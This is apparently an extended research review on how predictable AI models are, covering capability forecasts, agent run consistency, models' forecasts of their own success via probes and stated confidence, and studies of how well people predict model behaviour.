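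Forecasters got the direction right but expected slower progress. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, predicted that the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40 hours. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) judged the forecast much too conservative. METR's November update reportedly gives a horizon of a work week, or about 40 hours, for models such as GPT-6 Astra. This is at the upper end of Cotra's range, though METR measured it on a different set of tasks.

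AISI also revised its estimate of how fast time horizons for cybersecurity were growing. In November 2025 it estimated that they were doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had cut that to 4.7 months. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that newer models then surpassed that projection too. A forecaster using these trends had good reason to expect that models would soon solve some previously unsolved tasks, but could not tell which ones, or foresee that models would go from failing every attempt on the hardest network to succeeding on every attempt in a single generation.

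### Different routes to the same result

When an agent attempts the same task several times, each run can be used to predict the next. One can then directly compare how well the agent's steps and its result can be predicted.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, with about 31 tool calls per run. They used three open models and two scaffolds and repeated every combination ten times. Two runs on the same task typically diverged within the first 1% of their text. This happened even at temperature 0, a setting that in theory removes all randomness, because small numerical differences in the computation remain.

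The results varied much less. The table is calculated from the rates that Bjarnason and colleagues report for two of their agents over five runs.

| | DeepSWE-preview | Devstral-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 34.4% | 63.5% |
| Tasks solved in all five runs | 15.5% | 49.1% |
| Tasks solved in none of the five | 47.1% | 23.8% |
| Tasks with the same result in all five | 62.6% | 72.9% |
| The same, if all tasks were equally hard | 13% | 11% |

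For most tasks, then, one run predicts the next run's result well but its text poorly, which supports the level claim. The stronger agent's results were also more consistent, which fits the trend claim, but the two agents had different scaffolds, so the difference may not come from the models.

The steps an agent takes sometimes determine whether it succeeds. In one pair of runs, a model wrote the same 93 tokens (words or pieces of words) before the wording diverged slightly. In one run, the model then searched a single file and eventually put its change in the wrong place. In the other, it searched the whole directory, found the right place and succeeded.

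However, agents can word their replies differently and still take the same route, so it is fairer to compare their decisions. *LEAP* (2026) does this while testing a way to speed agents up. On benchmarks that involve using tools, tiny numerical differences changed at least one decision on most tasks, even ignoring the free text of replies. Yet the number of tasks solved never differed by more than three between the configurations compared, though two runs with the same total may have solved different tasks. Without the speed-up, repeated runs made identical decisions on every task, so anyone with an exact copy of that setup could have predicted the whole route by running it.

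An agent's route also looks more predictable when it is described in less detail. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) gave agents 19 office tasks, such as finding an email and scheduling a meeting with its sender. Repeated runs typically used the same tools in the same order but filled in different details. A forecaster could have predicted the plan without being able to predict the exact commands.

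Even someone who has seen almost all of an agent's run may be unable to predict whether it will succeed. *Divergent Paths* (2026) tested this with agents that question simulated patients, order tests and then give a diagnosis. For each agent, the experiment took 20 cases with mixed results, kept the record of each run up to the diagnosis, and had the agent repeat the diagnosis ten times from that record. For the three main agents, between 17% and 34% of the records led to substantial numbers of both right and wrong diagnoses. The cases were chosen because their results varied, so the share across all cases is probably lower. But for these records, the agent's earlier actions don't determine whether it succeeds, so a forecaster would have to predict the diagnosis itself.

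*Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) points out that an agent can fail the same way every time, so repeating the same route does not guarantee success. A forecaster who has seen such an agent fail can predict both its actions and its failure.

Successful runs can also be nearly identical. *Explicit Trajectory Diversity for RL-Based Post-Training of LLM Agents* (2026) compares two training methods on simulated household chores. In one example, the agent had to put a spray bottle in a cabinet, and all eight runs with each method succeeded. With the first method, seven of the eight runs took the same six actions. With the second, which rewards variety, the runs split into groups of three, four and one that looked for the bottle in different places.

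By the entropy formula, uncertainty about the route was about 0.5 bits under the first method and 1.4 bits under the second, though success was certain under both. The variety among successful runs therefore depends on the agent's training as well as on the task. If training makes an agent more reliable by teaching it one efficient route, both its success and its actions become easier to predict, contrary to what we would expect from the trend claim.

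## Models predicting their own success

All the forecasts so far came from outside the target model. A model can also forecast its own success. Researchers can either ask the model for a probability before it tries the task, or read its internal state after it has processed the question and before it writes the first word of its answer.

Vinge's principle does not limit a model that predicts its own success, since the predictor is no weaker than the system it predicts. But the model has to make the prediction before it attempts the task, so the prediction's accuracy depends on how much the question alone reveals about the outcome.

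### Training a model to forecast its own success

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) trained language models to estimate the probability that they know the answer to a question, called P(IK) for "I know". They had each model answer every trivia question in the training set 30 times, with some randomness, and recorded the share of right answers. They then trained the model to predict this share through an extra output that gives a single number at the end of the question. They also considered training the model to state a percentage in words, but saw no major gains in early experiments.

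The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, separated new trivia questions it would usually get right from the rest with an AUROC of 0.86. Trained on trivia alone, it also predicted its success well on simple arithmetic (0.93), but much less accurately on writing Python functions (0.69) and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems (0.62). Training on three more kinds of task raised the GSM8K figure to 0.75.

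The forecasts changed with the information in the prompt. On a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, the model forecast an 18% chance that it would answer correctly. When Kadavath and colleagues put a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question, the forecast rose to 78%, although they had trained the model only on questions without accompanying text.

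Such a forecast might reflect how hard a question is for any model rather than what this model knows. To separate the two, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of equal size and similar ability that were trained on different text. On trivia questions that only model A got right, A's average forecast was 46% and B's was 41%. On questions that only B got right, B's was 48% and A's was 41%. The forecasts therefore contain some information specific to each model, but the gaps are small. The forecasts seem to mostly reflect difficulty that both models share, which an outside assessor can also learn.

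### Reading the internal state

A language model processes text in layers, and each layer produces a list of thousands of numbers for every token. A *linear probe* is a weighted sum of the numbers from one layer. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) tested one of the simplest kinds on six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

They recorded each model's numbers at the last token of a trivia question, let the model answer, and marked the answer. They then averaged the numbers over all the questions the model got right, and separately over those it got wrong. If these averages are m₁ and m₀, the probe's direction is w = m₁ − m₀. A new question with numbers h gets the score

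(h − m) · w / |w|,

where m is the midpoint between the two averages. A positive score means that h is closer to the average for right answers.

Suppose the state had only two numbers, whose averages were (4, 1) before right answers and (2, 1) before wrong ones. A question with the state (3.5, 5) would score 0.5, which points to success. The second number doesn't affect the score because its average is the same in both groups.

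Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues compared the probe with the models' stated confidence and with an assessor that used embeddings of the question. They trained the probe and the assessor only on trivia. The table shows each method's average AUROC over the six models.

| Test questions | Probe | Stated confidence | Assessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
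| Which country a city is in | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| GSM8K | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.57 |

The assessor was slightly better on trivia, but the probe transferred much better to other factual questions and to arithmetic. This suggests that the internal state contains something more general than the wording of the question. The probe also gave some of its lowest scores to questions that a model answered with "I don't know", so it seems to pick up whatever leads a model to decline.

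None of the three methods worked well on GSM8K. The probe failed to transfer, but this does not show that the model's internal state lacks information about whether it will succeed. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, probes trained on mathematics questions predicted small models' success on mathematics with AUROCs mostly between 0.75 and 0.85. A direction that separates known facts from unknown ones is apparently of little use for predicting whether a chain of calculations will be correct.

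The largest model, Llama 3.3 70B, had the best probe results on trivia and Olympic medals. On arithmetic, its stated confidence scored 0.91 and its probe 0.84, so probes do not always outperform stated forecasts.

### What longer reasoning does to the forecast

*LLMs Encode Their Failures* also tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI with low, medium and high effort settings. At higher effort, it writes a longer chain of thought. The probes used the model's internal state before it began reasoning to predict whether the most common of its five answers would be right. The nonlinear probe is a small neural network, and the text predictor uses only the words in the question.

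| | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.6% | 91.4% | 92.0% |
| AUROC, linear probe | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| AUROC, nonlinear probe | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| AUROC, text predictor | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.58 |

The linear probe lost half of its advantage over guessing, while accuracy rose by about five percentage points. The nonlinear probe recovered most of the loss at high effort, so the state may still contain the information in a form that a weighted sum cannot extract.

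These figures are less reliable than they look because they are averages over three sets of questions, one of which has only 30. At high effort, the model got 28 of those 30 right. If each set counts equally, a third of the average depends on the two it got wrong, which is enough to produce much of the difference between 0.64 and 0.76.

In a larger test on 2,975 questions from a school mathematics competition, the probes predicted the model's success rate over five attempts. The rank correlation between the linear probe's forecasts and the results, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for none, fell from 0.58 at low effort to 0.40 at high effort. The nonlinear probe did worse this time, falling from 0.44 to 0.11. Part of the decline is expected, because a model that gets most questions right on every attempt has the same success rate on most of them, which leaves little to rank. On programming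 tasks, where longer reasoning barely changed the success rate, the linear probe's AUROC also barely changed (0.71 at low effort and 0.69 at high).

The model's internal state predicted how hard the competition questions were for students, with a correlation of 0.83 or 0.84 at every effort level. The model also wrote longer chains of thought on questions that students found hard, even when it could solve them reliably. So its state before answering reflects human difficulty more clearly than its own chance of success, and human difficulty and its chance of success diverge as it reasons longer.

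A model's internal state before it writes the first word depends only on the prompt, so no probe of that state can predict which attempts at the same question will succeed. Reading the state slightly later helps a little. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.71 for a predictor that included the state at the end of the prompt. Adding the states from the first 48 tokens of reasoning raised it to 0.76, usually before the model had stated any answer. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), a probe of the state after the first reasoning step had an AUROC of 0.79, 98% of the AUROC from the whole chain of thought. For DS-R1-7B, a small reasoning model, the first-step AUROC was 0.69.

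For small models with short chains of thought, much of the information a probe can use to predict success is available almost immediately. The GPT-OSS results suggest that less of it is available early when a model reasons for longer. This is plausible because a long chain of thought gives the model time to abandon a bad approach or spoil a good one. However, the results don't show that success is impossible to predict before the reasoning ends.

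### Asking for a probability

Outsiders cannot read the internal states of closed models, so they can only ask these models to predict their own success. Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for a probability of success before and after each answer. The average AUROC before answering was 0.61 on both factual questions and mathematics, and 0.73 on logic. After answering, forecasts improved most on mathematics, to 0.77, as expected if the calculation supplies much of the evidence. In five open models, probes of internal states before the answer beat the stated forecasts by 0.11 on facts, 0.09 on logic and 0.05 on mathematics.

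Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models from three families to forecast their own success on 1,140 short Python tasks. The researchers switched off hidden reasoning because a model could otherwise solve the task before giving its forecast. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most were better than chance at ranking the tasks by how likely they were to succeed.

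In a second experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered each model nine contracts in a row, each paying $1 for success and costing $1 for failure. They chose tasks so that the model could solve about half, and showed it the results of its earlier contracts. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half the contracts and began to make a profit. GPT-4.1 barely changed its acceptance rate and roughly broke even. Sonnet's AUROC had not improved, so its profit came from accepting fewer contracts, not from better distinguishing the tasks it could solve from those it couldn't.

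Larger software tasks are harder to forecast. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) ran three models on 100 SWE-bench Pro tasks. A separate agent built on the same model made the forecasts. Before the attempt, the agent could read the task description and the code but not run or change anything. After the attempt, it could also read the proposed fix.

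| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average forecast after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after the work | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after a search for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

With so few successes, the AUROCs are very uncertain. For forecasts made before the work, the 95% interval ran from 0.50 to 0.75 for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 0.49 to 0.78 for Opus 4.5, so neither was clearly better than guessing. Gemini's forecasts before the work averaged 99%, so they could hardly vary from task to task.

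Seeing the fix did not improve the agent's forecasts and may have made them worse. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking fix makes the forecasting agent more confident, whereas without one it has to consider what could go wrong. For a task about a web browser's dark mode, the agent estimated a 45% chance of success before seeing the fix, because the fix depended on a setting whose exact name it could not look up. After reading a tidy fix, it estimated 82%, but the fix failed.

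Telling the agent to look for bugs before forecasting reduced the calibration error for GPT-5.2-Codex from 0.42 to 0.30. A simple statistical rescaling of the original forecasts reduced it to 0.01. Someone with a record of past results can easily correct overconfidence this way, but cannot use rescaling to identify which tasks the model will fail.

How well a model predicts its own success also depends on what it is asked to consider. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) let models decline hard questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 28% right when it had to answer every question. On the questions it chose to answer, it got 35% right after reflecting on its confidence and 39% after reflecting on how much effort the question would take. Some other models gained much less, and Gemini 3 Flash improved by less than one percentage point with either request. A low AUROC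 for stated confidence may therefore be partly due to how the model was asked.

### Forecasts while the work goes on

If an agent's early steps revealed whether it would succeed, a user could stop an attempt that was going to fail. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had five open models, with 27 billion to a trillion parameters, search the web to answer difficult questions and forecast their own success at every step. At the end of a run, the average AUROC was 0.85. Halfway through, neither the stated forecast nor any measure based on the model's word probabilities exceeded 0.60, and none reached 0.70 even 90% of the way through.

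Li and colleagues attribute this to agents changing their approach during a run. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, 87% of runs contained at least one explicit switch to a new approach, with an average of 8.5 switches per run. A forecast made before a switch is about an approach the agent later drops. Forecasts made before the last switch were almost unrelated to the result, and those made after it became steadily more informative.

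In Kaddour and colleagues' software tasks, models' forecasts did not reliably improve partway through the work either. Opus 4.5's average forecast of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at the three-quarter mark, but the drop was nearly as large on tasks it failed as on tasks it solved. On SWE-bench Verified, Barkan and colleagues found that all the Claude Sonnet models instead became more overconfident as they worked. Only four of the ten models they tested were significantly better at telling their successes from their failures after submitting their work than after the first step.

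The end of a run is thus much more informative for web research than for software. A likely reason is that a BrowseComp question lists several clues, and the agent can check a candidate answer against them, whereas a software fix has to pass tests that the agent cannot see. By that stage the agent is checking an answer, so the 0.85 does not show that success was predictable.

Training can improve early forecasts. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) rewarded a small Qwen model for stating probabilities that matched the final result of its run. On recorded runs in three simulated environments, the forecasts' AUROC rose from near 0.5 to between 0.68 and 0.85. However, a baseline that used only the step number and output length scored between 0.79 and 0.86 and beat the trained forecasts in two of the three environments. Late steps are more common in failing runs,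 so a forecaster can improve a lot just by counting steps.

Hathidara also trained the agent on live household tasks and compared repeated attempts at the same task. The trained agent could recognise from its first step which tasks it would fail, but it was much worse at telling successful attempts at the same task from failed ones. This is what we would expect if early forecasts mostly reflect task difficulty and the rest of the outcome depends on what happens during the attempt.

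### Whether newer models forecast better

When a model forecasts its own success, each new generation changes both the predictor and the target, so even a clear improvement in forecasts across generations would be little evidence about the trend claim. That improvement would still matter to anyone deciding when to trust a new model.

The evidence that more capable models are better at predicting their own success is mixed. Kadavath and colleagues found that larger models' forecasts transferred better to new kinds of task. Barkan and colleagues compared models within each family on the Python tasks. As Claude models became more capable, their overconfidence fell steadily and their discrimination appeared to rise, but GPT and Llama models showed no such trend. The Claude models' discrimination also started low, and most of them still discriminated less well than several GPT and Llama models.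 On the longer software tasks, reasoning models did no better than the others.

*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) compared a leading open model, GLM-5.2, with two small ones on 100 command-line tasks. Each model saw only the task description before giving its forecast. The last column is calculated from the success rates.

| Model | Tasks solved | Average overconfidence | Brier score | Base-rate forecaster's Brier score |
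|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 73% | 13 points | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Tmax-9B | 55% | 22 points | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 38 points | 0.40 | 0.24 |

The strongest model had by far the best Brier score, but all three did worse than a forecaster who knew only their success rates. Lowering every forecast by the model's average overconfidence would reduce its Brier score by the square of that amount, to about 0.19, 0.25 and 0.26. These are close to the base-rate scores. GLM-5.2's advantage therefore seems to come from less inflated forecasts and a higher success rate, with little sign that it is better at identifying the tasks it will fail. (Suvarna and colleagues do not report AUROCs, which would show this directly.)

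A much stronger model was still badly overconfident in August 2026. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open mathematical conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. They then removed those that were unclear or already settled, which left 87. The model's average forecast for these was 62%, and it settled nine, or 10%.

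Part of this error comes from how the model chose the problems. When forecasts err in both directions, keeping only the high forecasts keeps more of the overestimates than of the underestimates. The model might have been less overconfident on conjectures someone else picked.

The ranking was better than the probabilities. The AUROC was 0.71, and the model solved 4 of the 17 conjectures with forecasts of 75% or more, compared with 5 of the other 70. Nine successes are too few for a precise estimate, and not all were independent, since one argument settled two linked problems and another settled three. A mathematician could still have used the ranking to decide where to use computing time.

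As probabilities, the forecasts were less accurate than a constant forecast of 50%, with a Brier score of 0.35 compared with 0.25. A constant forecast of 3%, GPT-6 Astra's success rate on the Erdős conjectures, would have scored about 0.10.

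## How well people predict AI systems

Vinge and Yudkowsky had human observers in mind, but researchers have tested people's forecasts far less than those of assessors or of the models themselves. The main experiments on people are also dated, since most of them concern GPT-4, a 2023 model far weaker than current ones.

### Forecasting success question by question

The best-known test is *A GPT-4 Capability Forecasting Challenge* (2023), a web game by the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini. Players estimated the probability that GPT-4 would answer each question correctly. The 28 questions ranged from naming the capital of France to finding the best move in tic-tac-toe.

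Carlini scored the players by log-loss. A player who assigns probability P to the actual outcome scores −ln P, so lower is better, and someone who says 50% every time scores 0.69. On Carlini's results page, the other players' average loss was worse than 0.69 on 26 of the 28 questions. It was better only on the questions about France's capital and integration by parts. Their average loss across all 28 questions was 1.40.

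*PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) describes the result more favourably, as marginally better than random guessing. Both descriptions can be right, because log-loss penalizes overconfidence severely. A player who always said 0.1% or 99.9%, and picked the right side 80% of the time, would score 1.38. A player who always said 10% or 90% would have to pick the wrong side 59% of the time to reach 1.40. The average loss therefore shows that many players were much too sure of themselves, but it reveals little about how well they could tell GPT-4's successes from its failures, which an AUROC would measure.

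Carlini also seems to have picked questions that people would misjudge, since he asks players to submit more that reveal GPT-4's "surprising capabilities or weaknesses", so people would probably do better on a random sample of ordinary requests. Still, the game shows a risk in applying Vingean uncertainty to language models, because people can feel sure of the outcome without good reason.

### How stronger models can mislead people

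Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people generalise from a model's answer to one question when predicting whether it will answer another correctly. Participants estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The study collected 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 tasks in MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard.

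For most random pairs of questions, seeing a model's answer to the first did not change anyone's estimate of whether it would answer the second correctly. When it did, the inference could be badly wrong. For example, participants who saw a correct answer to an economics question about saving and spending became more confident that the model could do basic arithmetic, but Llama-2 70B answered the economics question correctly and got the arithmetic wrong.

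Such inferences can make a stronger model perform worse in practice. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can also do multivariable calculus, but not simpler single-variable calculus. A user who sees the second model's successes may conclude that it can do all mathematics and give it single-variable problems too. It then makes more mistakes than the first model, which the user trusts only with arithmetic.

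To see whether this happens with real models, Vafa and colleagues trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict how people would revise their estimates. They compared the beliefs BERT predicted with the results of eight models. The table shows the scores for four of them. A higher score means the beliefs fit the results better. The columns are for users who rely on a model only when they are at least 50%, 90% or 99% confident in it. At 99%, a wrong answer counts 99 times as much as a right one.

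| Model | 50% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.382 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 had the best score of all eight models at 50% and the worst at 99%. Its lead at 50% is large, but its deficit at 99% is tiny and comes from only 500 sampled pairs of questions. At 99%, the score depends almost entirely on the questions the model got wrong. By BERT's estimate, people would have given those questions roughly a 60% chance of success whether the model was GPT-4 or Alpaca.

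The design also makes some reversal likely. BERT's input included the two questions and whether the first answer was right, but not which model had given it. A stronger model gets the first question right more often, which raises expectations for the second, even when the model then gets it wrong. Real users know which model they are using and have usually seen many of its answers, so their predictions could be better or worse than this.

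People can also base their predictions on how hard a question looks. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, tested this on 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families. The questions covered addition, anagrams, geography, science and practical jobs such as reformatting a schedule. Participants, most of them non-experts, estimated how often people would fail each question, and Zhou and colleagues converted these estimates to a difficulty scale from 0 to 100. Adding 24427 and 7120 scored 35, and unscrambling "elmtweoascnednkg" scored 97.

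Human expectations were a useful guide on average, since models failed more often on questions that looked harder to people, though this link was weak for BLOOM on addition. But there was almost no level of difficulty at which a user could count on a right answer. No LLaMA model answered 60% correctly even on the easiest questions. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty, with no clear gain on easy ones. The only exception was science, where GPT-4 was almost perfect up to medium difficulty.

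Zhou and colleagues also measured how steeply success falls as difficulty rises, and found a flatter curve for models tuned to follow instructions than for the raw versions. For an observer who relies on apparent difficulty, a flatter curve makes success harder to predict, which counts against the trend claim. Among the tuned models, however, stronger models did not have clearly flatter or steeper curves. Part of the problem may be that a single human judgment of difficulty is too crude, since ADeLe's more detailed ratings worked better for stronger standard models.

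The tuned models also failed differently. Early models often produced text that didn't answer the question, while GPT-4 almost always gave an answer, right or wrong. In a second experiment, participants checked models' answers and often accepted wrong ones. The only exceptions were easy additions and a wider range of anagrams, where answers are simple to check and participants rarely accepted wrong ones.

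Pacchiardi and colleagues cite this work as evidence that human predictions become unreliable as AI systems become more capable. That claim is somewhat stronger than the experiments support, because the participants estimated how hard the questions were for people and were never asked to predict whether a particular model would succeed.

There is little evidence about newer models. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues later collected dozens of examples in which models such as o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed easy questions or confidently answered ones beyond their ability. These anecdotes show that the problems persisted in models from 2024, but not how common they were. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have measured how well people predict, question by question, whether a current model will succeed.

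### Forecasting average scores

People might do better at forecasting a model's average score, which doesn't require predicting which questions it will fail. Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025), in *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, collected 2,290 published results for GPT-4 and GPT-4o. A language model wrote a description of each test and how the researchers had run it, leaving out the test's name and all results. Seven PhD students in language processing and machine learning each read 20 descriptions and predicted how accurate GPT-4 or GPT-4o had been. They had two or three minutes per description and could not look anything up.

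The students' predictions were off by 19.6 percentage points on average. Guessing the average of the true scores every time would have been off by 21.7 points, so the students' error was about 10% lower than this baseline. The baseline is demanding because nobody could know that average in advance. The correlation between the students' predictions and the true scores was 0.40.

GPT-5 had a smaller average error than the students on the same descriptions. On all the results from 2025, its average error was 14.8 points, about 36% lower than the constant guess's 23.0. Memory of published results is unlikely to explain this. When Park and colleagues tested GPT-5 on 79 results from papers that had only just appeared, its error was 15.0 points, compared with 25.5 for the constant guess.

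A radio programme sets some word puzzles for callers to solve within seconds and others for listeners to think about all week. Park and colleagues' system used descriptions of the two sets to predict that GPT-4o would solve 68% of the quick puzzles and 14% of the weekly ones. GPT-4o actually solved 65% and 6%.

Park and colleagues call the comparison exploratory. It used seven students working quickly, who are a weak sample of human ability, and it covered only two target models. GPT-5's error was slightly larger for GPT-4o (15.2 points) than for GPT-4 (13.9), but the two models' results came from different sets of tests, so the difference is hardly evidence about the trend claim.

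Forecasting the scores of future models also requires a view about the pace of progress. According to *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), forecasters at first badly underestimated progress on MMLU and on MATH, a set of competition problems. Forecasts on the website Metaculus for June 2023 scores were well calibrated. Cotra's forecast of time horizons for 2026 was too low, as the first MMLU and MATH forecasts had been.

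### Guessing a model's answer

Experiments on output prediction mostly come from research on explanations. If a model explains an answer well, the explanation should help people predict its answers to similar questions. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) calls this *counterfactual simulatability*. A person reads a question, the model's answer and its explanation, then infers the model's answer to a related question or decides that it can't be inferred. A good explanation has *generality*, meaning that it lets people infer answers to other questions, and *precision*, meaning that those inferences match the model's actual answers.

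*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compared such forecasts made with and without the explanation, again with GPT-4 as the target model. The 28 volunteers saw a yes/no question and GPT-4's answer, then predicted its answer to a follow-up question. For example, a question about whether a cheetah could outrun a car might be followed by one about a sports car. They were told to predict the model's answer rather than give their own. The table shows how often they were right.

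| Follow-up question | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Changes a word such as "some" or "all" | 82% | 84% |
| Adds a relevant fact | 76% | 82% |
| Replaces the key term | 76% | 80% |
| Written by Llama-3.3 | 58% | 58% |
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |
| Written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
| Reverses an assumption | 36% | 40% |
| **All** | **61.4%** | **63.4%** |

The volunteers did well when the follow-up was almost the same question, where many assumed that GPT-4 would give the same answer. They did worse than random guessing when the follow-up reversed an assumption.

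Explanations raised the volunteers' average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose by only two points, which could easily be chance with 700 forecasts in each condition. Some volunteers gave up a correct forecast because of a plausible detail that had no bearing on GPT-4's next answer. In the ADeLe preprint, Zhou and colleagues describe a similar result from an experiment on checking answers, where longer explanations made users more confident whether or not they were accurate.

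None of this tests the level claim, because anyone who knows the correct answer to a yes/no question can work out the model's output from a forecast of whether it will be right, and vice versa. Hong and Roth also did not report what the volunteers believed the answers to be. A volunteer who knew a lot about cheetahs could often have matched GPT-4's answers without understanding anything about GPT-4.

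### Testing both forecasts on the same people

No published study seems to have had the same people forecast both a model's success and its output. The closest is *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026), in which people forecast whether advances in AI research would happen, by which approach, and when. Given the same evidence about 100 events, they did better than GPT-4o on all three. Whether an advance happens is a kind of success and the approach is a kind of output, but of human researchers rather than an AI system.

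A direct test would give the same new tasks to perhaps five target models of increasing strength, including the best current ones. Some tasks would have one short answer, and others would have several acceptable solutions, such as programs that use different algorithms. The researchers would run every model many times on each task to measure how often it succeeds and how often it produces each kind of output.

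Participants would first try the tasks themselves, which would give an estimate of a, the predictor's own accuracy in the inequality m ≤ 1 + a − p. The researchers would randomly assign each participant to one target model and show them a sample of its graded work. For each new task, the participant would give a probability that the model succeeds, and a probability for each of four candidate outputs and for "something else". On the open-ended tasks, two of the candidates would be acceptable and two would not, so knowing which outputs are acceptable would not be enough to predict the model's output. Half of the participants would forecast success first and the other half the output, in case one forecast influences the other.

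This design could measure Vingean uncertainty directly. Suppose a participant cannot tell the four candidate outputs apart and gives each a 25% chance. Since two are acceptable, these forecasts imply a 50% chance of success. If the same participant gives the model a 90% chance of success, and models do succeed on 90% of such tasks, the participant knows something about the result that is missing from the output forecasts. The measure would be the difference between the two success estimates, which here is 40 percentage points.

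The study would have to be larger than earlier ones. It would need about 2,000 forecasts per target model to detect a 0.05 drop in AUROC from one model to another, and more if many forecasts are about the same tasks. Combining forecasts might also reveal knowledge that individual forecasters' overconfidence hides. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* suggests using prediction markets to do this, and notes that researchers have hardly explored them.

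If the trend claim holds for people, their forecasts of what a model will output should lose their advantage over the baseline as models get stronger, while their forecasts of whether it will succeed should keep theirs. If both advantages shrink at the same rate, people are getting worse at predicting models in general, and the claim is false for them.

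## Experiments in predicting what a model will say or do

Few people have tried to forecast a language model's outputs, but researchers have had other language models make many thousands of these forecasts. Models are convenient predictors because researchers can train them on the target model's past answers, then compare their forecasts with the target's forecasts of its own answers.

### Training one model to predict another

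In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) used a design called cross-prediction. They first collected a target model's answers to short prompts, such as an unfinished sentence or a list of animals to continue. They then reduced each answer to a property, such as its second character, whether it was an even number, or whether it favoured the more profitable option. If the target completes "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji", the second character is "u".

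Next, Binder and colleagues fine-tuned the target model and a different model on the same set of about 30,000 facts about the target. Both models then had to predict the same properties for new kinds of prompt, without writing out any reasoning. They asked for a property of the answer because a model asked for the whole answer could just respond to the prompt as usual.

The baseline was the target's most common answer to each type of question. If a target continues number sequences with an even number 80% of the time, a forecaster who always says "even" is right 80% of the time without looking at the sequence. The table shows accuracy after training.

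| Target model | Predicted by itself | Predicted by the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (by GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (by Llama) |

GPT-4o was the more capable model, yet it predicted Llama much less accurately than Llama predicted itself. More training data barely improved its accuracy, which levelled off at 35.2%. Llama predicted GPT-4o only slightly better than the baseline. Before any training, GPT-4o had predicted itself with 32.6% accuracy, also only slightly above the baseline.

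Binder and colleagues suggest that a model predicts itself by working out its answer internally and then reading off the answer's property. If so, it is in effect running a copy of itself, and Vinge's principle does not apply. The outsider's results matter more here. After training on thousands of examples of the first model's behavior, another model of roughly similar strength had learned very little about the first model's exact words.

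The target's advantage disappeared in two kinds of test. In the first, the answer was long, and even the target could not beat the baseline when predicting, for instance, the sentiment of its own film review or the name of the main character in its own story. In the second, the models predicted whether Llama, the target, would change its answer after a user asked "Are you sure?" GPT-4o was right 76.5% of the time and Llama 74.5%, against a baseline of 50%. An outside model could thus learn a broad tendency as well as the target could, but not the details of the target's wording.

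The models in this experiment are now old. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, repeated the self-prediction training on newer ones:

| Model | Before training | After training | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 45.8% | 73.6% | 43.2% |
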